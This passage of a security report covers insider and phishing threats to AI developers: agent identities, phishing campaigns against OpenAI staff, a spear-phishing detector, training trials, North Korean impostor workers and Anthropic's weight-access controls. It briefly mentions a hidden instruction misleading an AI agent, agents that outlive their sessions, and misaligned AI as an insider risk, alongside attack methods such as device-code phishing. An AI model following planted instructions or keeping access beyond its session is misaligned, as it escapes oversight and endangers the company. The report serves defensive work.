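With separate names, the detector can keep one baseline for Peters and another for her agent. The agent's baseline can be much narrower, because an agent assigned to fix a test has no reason to read the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should cover only defined actions and expire after a set time, and that the agent should not be able to transfer them. It also raises the problem of agents that keep running after the person who started them has signed off. The company has to decide whether their access ends, passes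 to someone else or needs fresh approval. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a related proposal for a central register that names an accountable owner for every agent identity.

Tracing an agent is even harder when it crosses from one company to another. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites an intrusion that year at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the company behind the agent, and the connection became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged.

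Companies may need to change their rules as well as their software. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person. An AI agent with the same access can therefore fall outside a monitoring programme, although it too can leak or destroy information. They recommend continuous monitoring of such agents and a clear procedure for withdrawing their access.

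It is too early to tell how well agent identities will work. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the proposals as early-stage and listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the open problems. Agent identities would also give detectors more accounts to score. If each of 5,000 employees runs ten agents a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would add 50 false alerts a day to the five from employees' own accounts.

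Logging the agent under a separate name also doesn't show whose idea an action was. If Peters tells her agent to copy the weights, the log will correctly record that the agent acted on her authority, but the entry will look the same if a hidden instruction misled the agent. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the agent's instructions and everything it read before it acted, so the company has to keep those records along with the access log.

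## Phishing of AI company staff and experiments in detecting it

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal a password or install malicious software. Spear phishing targets a few chosen people with a pretext that fits their work. Hackers have tried spear phishing on OpenAI's staff. Researchers have tested ways to detect or prevent phishing at a US national laboratory, a large logistics and finance company, and a Californian healthcare provider.

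### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 hackers emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. They attached a compressed file named "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut. Anyone who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages, while a program called SugarGh0st started in the background. SugarGh0st lets its operator run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files. The security industry calls the group SweetSpecter, and OpenAI suspects it is based in China (OpenAI, *SweetSpecter*, 2024).

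OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source, which had seen the emails sent to employees' work and personal accounts. Its security team contacted the likely targets and found that existing controls had stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox. OpenAI did not say which control had worked, or what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover. If an employee had opened the attachment on a personal computer, OpenAI's logs would probably not have recorded it.

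The email security company Proofpoint described the campaign in its *Security Brief* without naming the target. It counted fewer than ten recipients, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. The hackers wrote from a free email account, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint found traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns but could not link the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence.

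Email filters can check an attachment for malicious behavior by opening it on an isolated machine and recording what it does. A link to a fake sign-in page, or a friendly first email with no link, is harder to filter.

### Later attempts on staff, contacts and suppliers

Another group that Proofpoint considers aligned with China used this gentler approach in July 2026. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419. Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) reports that it targeted the Microsoft 365 accounts of US experts on AI policy. The hackers first proposed a collaboration on AI, then steered their targets to websites that stole passwords. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) puts the number of targets at fewer than ten.

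The people TA419 impersonated included an Anthropic employee and a former White House official, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The targets were policy experts, but AI developers have policy staff who regularly write to such people. An attacker who hijacked an expert's account could use it to send those staff convincing phishing emails.

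In June 2026 attackers created ChatGPT workspaces that looked as if they belonged to real companies, then used OpenAI's system to invite those companies' employees. The invitations came from OpenAI's real address and passed the usual checks on the sender, according to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site. An employee who accepts may type company secrets into a workspace the attackers control.

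Other attackers exploit interest in AI products. According to *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026), the security company ANY.RUN analyzed 1,258 suspicious samples and showed how fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides steal company passwords and browser session data.

Attackers can also reach a developer through its software suppliers. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group released 84 malicious files through TanStack, a free set of components for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and that the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence that the attackers accessed user data or harmed its production systems or intellectual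 property. Better email filters or training would not have prevented the attack, because it didn't rely on deceiving anyone with a message.

### Scoring a clicked link

*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for emails that lead to fake sign-in pages. The researchers tested it on 372.5 million emails that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, sent or received between March 2013 and January 2017. They also had records of web visits and sign-ins, but not the text of the emails.

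Simple rules raise too many alerts on a collection this large. An alert for new sender names would have gone off more than 1.1 million times, even if limited to names that never became regular correspondents. Checking whether a familiar name has a new address is little better, because 52 percent of sender names with at least 100 emails had more than one address. This can happen when people write from home or share a name.

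The detector therefore examines only emails with a link that someone clicked, and gives each click four numbers. Two describe the website: how many times employees had visited it before, and how many days before the email arrived the first of those visits took place. The other two describe the sender, and they depend on which of three kinds of impersonation the detector is looking for:

- For an unknown sender, such as a fake help desk, it counts the days on which the name and the address had each sent email before.
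- For a familiar name with a false address, it counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together, and the weeks in which the name had sent email every working day. A name that writes daily is one that people trust, so here a high number is more suspicious.
- For a colleague's hijacked account, it looks at the city from which the sender signed in, and counts how many employees had signed in from there and how often this sender had.

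The software then compares each click with every other click. If lower numbers are more suspicious, the score of click E is:

score(E) = the number of other clicks X for which Eᵢ ≤ Xᵢ in all four numbers i

The table works this out for five invented clicks, using the version for unknown senders.

| Clicked email | Earlier visits to the site | Days since first visit | Days name seen | Days address seen | Score |
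|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to an unknown "AI security summit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Newsletter from a small society | 40 | 300 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| New sender, link to a well-known journal | 900 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colleague's name, new private address, new site | 2 | 1 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Weekly bulletin | 5,000 | 1,200 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The summit invitation is at least as suspicious as each of the others on every measure, so it scores 4. The email with the colleague's name scores 0 despite its new address and almost unvisited site, because the name is so familiar. The second version of the detector, for familiar names with false addresses, is meant to catch emails like this one. Ordinary statistical methods would also flag clicks that are extreme in only one respect, including harmless ones such as a click on a site with exceptionally many visits.

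The laboratory's security team allowed the detector ten alerts a day. The detector found 17 of 19 known spear-phishing campaigns, including two successful password thefts that the laboratory had not known about before. The best of three standard methods found four campaigns with the same number of alerts, and would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17. One of the two campaigns that the detector missed hosted its fake page on Dropbox, so the page benefited from Dropbox's good reputation and the laboratory could not see the visits.

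The detector raised a median of seven alerts a day, or roughly 500 for each campaign it found over the 1,232-day test. Precision was therefore very low, as expected when attacks are rare. However, the alerts were unusually quick to check. Analysts dismissed 98 percent of them in about two seconds each after reading the subject, sender and link, and spent about 30 seconds on each of the rest. At ten alerts a day, checking them would take one person about 13 minutes a month.

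These 19 campaigns include only those found through the laboratory's incident records or by checking alerts from versions of the same detector, so the true share of attacks caught could be lower. The detector also could not follow links to encrypted websites, which now make up most of the web, so a company copying the method would need software on employees' laptops or records of the site names they connect to.

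It would not have helped against SweetSpecter, whose emails carried an attachment instead of a link. It would probably have missed the fake ChatGPT workspaces too, because the sender and the website were both genuine and familiar to many employees.

### How quickly employees report phishing

Employees who notice a suspicious email can report it before anyone else clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) measured how well this works at a company with more than 56,000 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees and added a reporting button to their email program. Other employees also got the button, for a total of about 21,000 people.

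About 10 percent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one would very probably do so within five minutes. They saw no sign that employees tired of reporting over the 15 months, and employees who received feedback from the company on their correct reports went on to report more.

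About 68 percent of the reports were correct, or 79 percent if reports of spam are counted as correct. Software checked every report first, which left the IT department with about 1.5 a day to decide by hand. In the last five months, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails.

Spear phishing emails go to fewer people, so the company is less likely to receive a report. Suppose eight people receive an email and each has a 22 percent chance of reporting it, the rate among participants who used computers all day for varied work. The chance of at least one report is then about 86 percent. If each person's chance is 10 percent, it drops to 57 percent. The real chances may be lower, since the study's test emails imitated mass phishing and a well-researched email is harder to recognise. AI developers' staff may be better at spotting phishing than retail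 or logistics workers, but Lain and colleagues don't know whether their results apply to software companies.

Of the people who fell for a simulated phishing email and had not seen a page telling them so, only 6 percent reported it immediately. Victims know what they typed and when, so an AI developer has good reason to make reporting easy and not punish those who report.

### Two trials of phishing training

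Many companies send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The trial by Lain and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to see this page when they clicked. The trained half clicked on 3,593 simulated emails, about 6.1 percent of those they were sent, and the untrained half clicked on 3,087, about 5.2 percent. In a later survey, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. They may have trusted the company to protect them and become less careful.

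*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger trial of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing between January and October 2023. Employees in a control group saw only an error page after clicking. Four other groups each saw a different kind of training, which was either general or based on the email they had just fallen for, and was presented either as a plain page or as interactive questions.

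Training helped slightly, lowering the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points relative to the control group. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The vacation email drew clicks from 31.0 percent of the control group and from 29.9 to 32.0 percent of each trained group. By the end of the eight months, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

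More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests than others in the interactive groups, though people who choose to finish may already be more careful. The mandatory annual security course made no measurable difference, as employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

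Training did slight good in one trial and slight harm in the other, perhaps because Lain and colleagues tested a single, mostly static page. Neither trial showed nearly enough benefit to rely on, since an attacker may need only one employee to click. A short warning above the email worked far better in the trial by Lain and colleagues, cutting the click rate from about 10 percent to under 4 percent. That result somewhat overstates the benefit because the warnings appeared only on test emails. In daily use they would also appear on legitimate emails that look odd, and staff might learn to ignore them.

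### Messages and voices made with AI

SweetSpecter's members used ChatGPT while they were attacking OpenAI. After the tip in May 2024, OpenAI found accounts that shared the group's computer infrastructure. The account users had asked which themes would interest government employees, how to name attachments so that filters would not block them, and how to reword a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that its models had not given the group new abilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) described Korean-language accounts that the company had banned for getting help with malware, phishing and password theft.

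OpenAI assessed SweetSpecter in October 2024, and models have become much more capable since. These cases also show only how hackers used AI, not whether its help led more people to click. In the San Diego results, one pretext attracted more than 15 times as many clicks as another, so the danger may be that an attacker who can easily write and try out a hundred pretexts has a better chance of finding a strong one.

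The detector tested at the Berkeley laboratory does not analyze the text of emails, so better writing does not directly help an attacker evade it. AI may still help by making it easier to build up a harmless history for a false address. Ho, Sharma and colleagues noted that an attacker could do this by sending ordinary emails for several days before the attack. They expected this to be risky, since each email is another chance for someone to notice the impersonation. A language model can now keep up a plausible exchange about a conference or a joint paper for weeks, with little effort from the attacker.

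Attackers can also avoid email by using a cloned voice over the phone. Software can imitate a person's voice from a recording, and many AI researchers have given talks or interviews that anyone can download. An attacker could call the company's help desk in a researcher's voice, claim to have lost a phone and a hardware key, and ask for a new way to sign in. The attackers in the SweetSpecter and TA419 campaigns are only known to have used email, and there is little public evidence of voice cloning being used against AI developers.

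The help desk can guard against a faked voice without having to recognise it. It can end the call and ring the employee's number on file, ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, or require a visit to the office. For anyone who can read model weights, the company can require two-party authorisation, so that one help desk worker can't reset the account alone.

### What a hijacked account looks like in the logs

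If a deception succeeds, access logs provide the next chance to catch the intruder. The table traces an invented attack on the researcher H. Peters.

| Time | Record | Entry | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Web traffic | First visit by anyone at the company to a site linked in an email | A new conference |
| 09:16 | Sign-in | Peters's account on an unfamiliar device in another city | A new laptop on a work trip |
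| 09:21 | Account settings | A second hardware key for her account | A spare in case she loses the first |
| 09:30 | Email settings | A rule that deletes messages about account security | Hardly any |
| 10:05 | Documents | 60 documents about another team's experiments | A new project |
| 11:40 | Code repository | Copies of eight projects she has never opened | A wide code review |

An alert for every new device or location would overwhelm the analysts. The Berkeley laboratory had about 4,200 employees, according to *Detecting Credential Spear-phishing Attacks at LBNL* (Sharma, Ho and colleagues, 2017). It recorded 219,027 sign-ins from outside network addresses that the account holder had never used before, or about 155 a day. The email detector therefore required several unusual signs together before it raised an alert. An employee who often signed in from a distant home did not trigger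 one, but a colleague's account could if it sent a link to a little-known site after signing in from a city that nobody at the laboratory had used. This version of the detector found both known attacks from hijacked accounts.

An intruder can get past a location check by connecting through a computer in the victim's city. The entries from 09:21 onwards are then more useful, because the intruder still has to secure lasting access and find something worth taking. Peters sometimes has to open unfamiliar documents for her work, but she would seldom do so on the same morning that she registers a new key and starts deleting security messages.

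The security team has to end the session, replace the password, and delete any key the intruder registered, because that key would otherwise still work. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI revoked sessions and replaced credentials and the certificates that identify its software as genuine, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*.

### What sign-in keys stop

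A password plus a six-digit code from a phone is weak protection against a modern fake sign-in page. The page can act as a reverse proxy, which relays everything the victim types to the real website and sends the replies back. When the victim enters a valid code, the real site accepts it and the attacker keeps the signed-in session.

A phishing-resistant hardware key prevents this. When Peters registers her key with a website, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. To sign her in, the site sends a random number, her browser adds the address it is actually connected to, and the key signs the result. On a fake page the address is wrong, so even if Peters doesn't notice, the key has no matching secret and produces nothing the attacker can pass on.

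Attackers have therefore turned to methods in which the victim signs in on the real site. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes campaigns in November 2026 that combined reverse proxies with device-code phishing. Device codes are meant for equipment without a proper keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen shows a short code, which the user enters on a website from a laptop to connect the screen to their account. In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a code for their own machine and sends it to the victim, for example as part of an event registration. When the victim enters the code on Microsoft's real page and signs in with a real key, Microsoft connects the attacker's machine to the victim's account.

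| Attack | Does the key stop it? | Another control |
|---|---|---|
| Fake page that relays the sign-in | Yes, if the account accepts no weaker method | None needed for this step |
| Device-code phishing | No | Switch off device codes for staff who don't need them |
| Malicious software or theft of session data | No | Tie each session to one laptop and end it after a few hours |
| Call to the help desk in a cloned voice | No | Call back on a known number and require a second approver |
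| Invitation to an attacker's workspace | No | Block workspaces that the company has not approved |

Keeping a weaker sign-in method for emergencies can undo the benefit of a security key, because an attacker can claim on a fake sign-in page that the key isn't working and ask for a text-message code instead. But the sign-in log shows which method someone used. If an employee has used her key every day for a year, a sign-in by text message or device code should trigger an alert, and few honest employees will set one off.

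## Job applicants with false identities

A hardware key keeps outsiders out of an employee's account, but it doesn't help if the company has hired an impostor and sent them the key. Thousands of North Korean IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, seek remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen, borrowed or invented identities. Their government takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and uses the money partly to fund nuclear weapons. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year. Gerut's *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (2025) reported an earlier United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million.

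### How the scheme works

The worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities that helped North Korean workers get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Other workers pay Americans to lend their names, appear on camera or hand over social media accounts with years of ordinary activity.

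After hiring the worker, the company ships a laptop to a US address. A paid helper there, whom the FBI calls a facilitator, connects it to the home internet, and the worker controls it from abroad. A home that hosts such machines is called a laptop farm. The security company Nisos gained access to one with about 20 laptops, each representing a fake employee at a different company. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The FBI has found that workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so they lose less in a single raid.

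Christina Chapman of Arizona hosted laptops for workers who got jobs at 309 US companies between 2020 and 2023, often through staffing agencies, according to Security Affairs' *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea*. The Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* puts the scheme's revenue at more than $17 million. Chapman charged $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025), about 1 percent of that revenue.

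Many of these workers do the job and seem to want mainly the salary. But the FBI warns that they almost always take data too, because most have to record their screens to document their daily work. The recording runs on the worker's own computer, which may be several connections away from the company's laptop, so the company's access log would show only that the worker opened the files. At an AI developer, such recordings could capture all the code and research notes the worker read, including algorithmic insights, even if the worker never copied a file. Some workers also threaten to publish a company's data unless it pays them.

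### Minh Vong's 13 employers

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen, worked in a nail salon in Bowie, Maryland. According to Gerut, he told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had approached him through a mobile game. James said Vong could legally make money by getting software jobs and letting James use his accounts. James lived in Shenyang in north-eastern China, and prosecutors believe he is probably North Korean.

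On 30 January 2023, James applied in Vong's name for a job open only to US citizens at a technology company in Virginia. The résumé listed a university degree and 16 years of experience as a developer, but Vong had neither, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

The company held two video interviews. A senior developer conducted the first, took a screenshot and recommended the candidate. The chief executive conducted the second on 28 March. In that interview the real Vong held up his driver's licence and passport, and the company took another screenshot. Investigators believe the man in the first screenshot was a North Korean worker. Comparing the two screenshots could have stopped the hiring that day. Checking the documents for forgery would not have helped, because they were Vong's own.

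The company assigned Vong to a Federal Aviation Administration contract involving software that defence and security agencies also use. It sent him a laptop with administrator rights, and he installed remote-access software on it for James. From March to July 2023, James and possibly others did the work from China, and someone using Vong's name discussed his tasks at a daily video meeting. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint Charges Two Men With Conspiracy To Commit Wire Fraud* alleged that people in China attended these meetings while Vong worked at the salon.

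The company discovered the fraud almost by accident. It applied for a security clearance for Vong, learned that he might have a second job, and fired him. The chief executive then showed Vong's picture to the senior developer, who said Vong was not the man he had interviewed or the man in the daily meetings. Neither Gerut nor the Department of Justice mentions an alert about the remote-access software, although a simple rule could have raised one on the day Vong installed it.

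That job had paid more than $28,000. Vong admitted that at least 13 companies had hired him between 2021 and 2024, and together they paid more than $970,000. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

### How close the scheme has come to AI developers

In 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, hired a North Korean worker for its internal AI team, according to TechTarget's *KnowBe4 catches North Korean hacker posing as IT employee*. He used a stolen American identity and passed a background check, reference checks and four video interviews. As soon as his laptop arrived, he started loading malicious software onto it. According to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024), security software alerted the company's analysts, who called to offer help and became suspicious of his answers. The company caught him before he reached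 its internal network, but a worker who simply did the job would not have triggered that alert.

Another case involved a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas opened its files remotely and took technical data, some of it export-controlled. This person was part of a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

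Neither company trains leading AI models, so these cases don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has hired or nearly hired such a worker. It would not be surprising if one of them had, since US agencies say that hundreds of the country's 500 largest companies have done so, but this is speculation. Prosecutors often identify victims only by state or industry, so an AI developer could be among them without the public knowing.

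### How AI helps the applicants

North Korean workers use AI to write résumés and help answer interview questions, according to *Thousands of North Korean IT workers are infiltrating corporate America* (Friden, 2026). *How Fake N. Korean Remote Workers Infiltrate Tech Jobs* (Newser, 2025) describes an applicant whose glasses reflected chat messages scrolling by during the call. A person or a program could have sent the messages. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos infiltrated a group that relied on AI in interviews.

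Many applicants were using AI to disguise their voices or change their faces on calls in 2024, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). The FBI (2025) advises interviewers to ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make a generated image malfunction, and to point the camera out of a window. The hand test will become less useful as the software improves, and it cannot detect a paid stand-in who shows his own face.

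AI has also made an older warning sign, clumsy translation, less reliable. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by 11 countries, notes that language models can produce convincing profiles and messages in a second language.

Less is known about how much of the work AI does once these workers are hired. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that they use AI throughout their operations, according to VPN Central's *OFAC sanctions DPRK IT worker network tied to fake remote jobs*. Google's threat researchers found one worker who ran at least 12 false personas in late 2024. A coding agent would make it easier for one person to hold several jobs, but Google's finding does not show that this worker used one. Some workers hand the job to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. Nobody has published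 a measurement of how many more applicants get hired because of AI.

### What each check can establish

The FBI's guidance covers the whole period from application to daily work. The table lists the main checks and some ways around them.

| Stage | Check | What it can establish | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Calls to past employers and universities | The named person has the history on the résumé | A stolen identity with a real history |
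| Interview | Passport or driver's licence | The document is genuine and fits the person on screen | Someone like Vong who lends his own identity |
| Interview | Live video, with a saved picture | The same face appears at every stage | Face-swapping software, or one stand-in for every call |
| Before the first day | Fingerprints or a meeting in person | A real person matches the documents | A stand-in who then hands over the job |
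| Before the first day | Laptop sent only to the address on the identity document | The delivery matches the claimed home | A facilitator who lives there |
| First weeks | Sign-in location | Where the laptop connects to the internet | A laptop farm |
| First weeks | Search for remote-control software and devices | Someone elsewhere may be operating the laptop | A device that looks like an ordinary keyboard |
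| First weeks | Working hours | The time zone in which the person probably lives | A worker who keeps American hours |

An interviewer can also ask about things that are hard to look up. Harrison Leggio, who founded a cryptocurrency start-up, interviewed an applicant who claimed to have worked at the same company as him at the same time. The applicant named the wrong programming languages and described a way of organising teams that the company didn't use (Fortune, 2025). Asking an applicant to insult Kim Jong-un is a less convincing test, because a stand-in from another country could pass it easily. In a video that spread online in April 2026, an interviewer asked a suspected North Korean to do this, and the applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call, according to Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*.

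The Virginia company checked skills in one interview and documents in another, which let one man pass the first and another pass the second. An AI developer could check both in one meeting, preferably in person, and have the applicant explain some code there, a test Vong would probably have failed. The manager can then compare a saved picture of the applicant with the person who joins the team's video calls, in case a stand-in attended the meeting and then handed the job to someone else.

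Remote control is easiest to spot when it uses a known program such as AnyDesk or TeamViewer. Some facilitators instead attach a small device, such as a PiKVM, which sends the laptop's screen over the internet and returns the worker's keystrokes. This requires no software on the laptop, but the laptop's log of USB devices may show the connection. The security company Huntress found PiKVM devices this way in 2026, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026).

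Huntress also investigated three healthcare employees who presented themselves as Chinese nationals. Six months of records showed repeated sign-ins through services that hide a user's location. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. That is also 9 a.m. in Seoul and 8 a.m. in Beijing, so the hours alone did not identify the country. Huntress found that two employees at one company had submitted pictures of the same identity card, with matching damage visible on the back.

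### Why an impostor's own baseline looks normal

An impostor's account, unlike a hijacked one, has no earlier period of legitimate use to compare against. If a worker in China has remotely controlled a laptop in a Texas house since the first day, monitoring software will treat the connection, working hours and remote-control device as normal. The worker also opens the documents and code that the job requires, so that access looks normal too.

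The scoring method used earlier for the researcher H. Peters shows the effect when applied to D. Hale, an invented impostor whose account several people share. The table describes an ordinary day for Hale.

| Feature | Hale's usual day | A colleague's usual day | Today | Distance from Hale's past | Distance from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of activity outside office hours | 300 ± 40 | 30 ± 40 | 310 | 0.3 | 7 |
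| Hours signed in | 15 ± 1 | 9 ± 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Documents opened | 40 ± 10 | 40 ± 15 | 42 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The distances from Hale's own past add up to 0.5 and those from colleagues to about 10. The average is about 5, well below the threshold of 12 that would have flagged Peters's account. Scoring Hale only against colleagues would raise the score, but it would do the same for an honest employee who works at night. If Hale's operators worked office hours, even the comparison with colleagues would show little difference.

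Analysts therefore need to compare the account with facts from outside its own history, such as the home address and time zone the person claimed. Fixed rules against unapproved remote-control tools also work from the first day. Comparing employees with each other can reveal shared bank details or network addresses. A personal baseline may still help later, for example if Hale does six months of ordinary work and then suddenly copies a checkpoint. It won't reveal the screen recording, because that began on the first day and doesn't change the account's behaviour.

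### The cost to honest applicants

Several of the warning signs are common among honest people. The founder in Newser's account had noticed accents, noisy backgrounds and poor connections, but an honest applicant calling from a shared flat abroad might have any of these. Many remote workers hide their location for privacy, and many applicants improve their résumés with AI. In its October 2026 guidance, the FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and rejecting qualified applicants. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names, since the real owner of a stolen identity may later apply for a job.

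Suppose 1,000 people apply for remote jobs at an AI developer and 10 are impostors. If a rule based on accents and bad connections flags 8 of the impostors and 10 percent of the others, it flags 99 honest people, so only about 7 percent of those flagged are impostors. Rejecting everyone flagged would be unfair and could break discrimination law. The company would also lose good researchers, many of whom come from abroad.

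Verifying facts about applicants is fairer than guessing from their manner or origin, but it can still burden them. Travelling to an office takes time and money, and may require a visa. The developer can reduce this burden by asking only finalists to come, paying for their travel and offering to meet at an office in their own country. Trips for 20 finalists at $1,500 each would cost $30,000, which is small compared with the value of the research they might see. National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Hidden Threats in Remote Hiring* (2025) notes that employers must also comply with laws on background checks and automated decisions.

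The developer should apply the same checks to everyone in a role, including contractors, because many impostors arrive through staffing companies. A new employee who fails one check should get a chance to explain. If the delivery address is different, for example, she may have just moved and can prove it with a lease. The FBI advises companies to complete the background check before giving a new employee access to any system. An AI developer can also withhold access to model weights and unrelated code for the first few months, which hardly affects an honest newcomer if the early work does not need them.

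## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they do

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind about how it protects model weights from its own staff. It admits that its current standard doesn't cover the employees who can get access to those weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their controls more generally. Much of the detail about how they treat insiders therefore comes from court cases and journalists' sources.

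### How Anthropic controls access to weights

Anthropic manages the most severe risks from its models under a voluntary plan called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections from that plan, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some of these limit what users can get the model to do, and the others are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls.

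An employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Under this rule, the account of the invented researcher H. Peters could not have copied 640 gigabytes of weights in the evening unless a colleague had recently approved it. The analyst could also read the reason she gave. The rule is weaker if colleagues approve each other's requests out of politeness, or if two of them collude.

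Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the environments that hold the weights. In 2025 it called these egress limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until it would be very hard for a thief to copy a model before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company had to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which it says has already helped with detection. Employees' laptops run only approved programs, which would probably have stopped Minh Vong from installing remote-access software for the man who did his job from China.

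For monitoring, Anthropic collects security logs centrally, generates automatic alerts and sets out decoys. Its October 2024 plans, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page, were more specific. They included planting fake model weights, giving staff different clearance levels, encouraging them to report insider risks and sweeping offices for listening devices. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

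Fake weights can help detect rare threats. Nobody needs them for work, so an alert that someone has opened them is much more likely to indicate a real threat than an alert about an unusual download. But an insider who knows which training runs are real can avoid the fake weights.

### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

The standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, a distinction Anthropic bases on access rather than skill. Basic insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard also excludes anyone working for a foreign state, whatever their access.

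| Invented employee | Access to systems that process weights | Covered by ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | None | Yes |
| Researcher who can request a checkpoint for an afternoon | Temporary, on request | No |
| Administrator of the weight store | Permanent | No |
| Recruiter working secretly for a foreign government | None | No |

Peters would therefore count as sophisticated even if she stole clumsily. The approval rule would still apply to her and might well stop her, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls as a whole would stop her.

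Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons in its change log. ASL-3 addresses the danger that people with basic scientific training use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing those safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the total risk.

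The second argument is weaker than the first. If even one employee publishes the weights, everyone has a model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely, but the harm one thief could do depends little on how many possible thieves there are. The argument also covers only weapons, but an employee who sells the weights to a competitor does serious commercial harm even if nobody uses them to build a weapon.

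Anthropic's models also run on other companies' computers. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protection and access logs. The definition of an insider doesn't specify how it applies to a partner's engineers, some of whom may be able to access the machines that hold the weights.

### What changed in later versions

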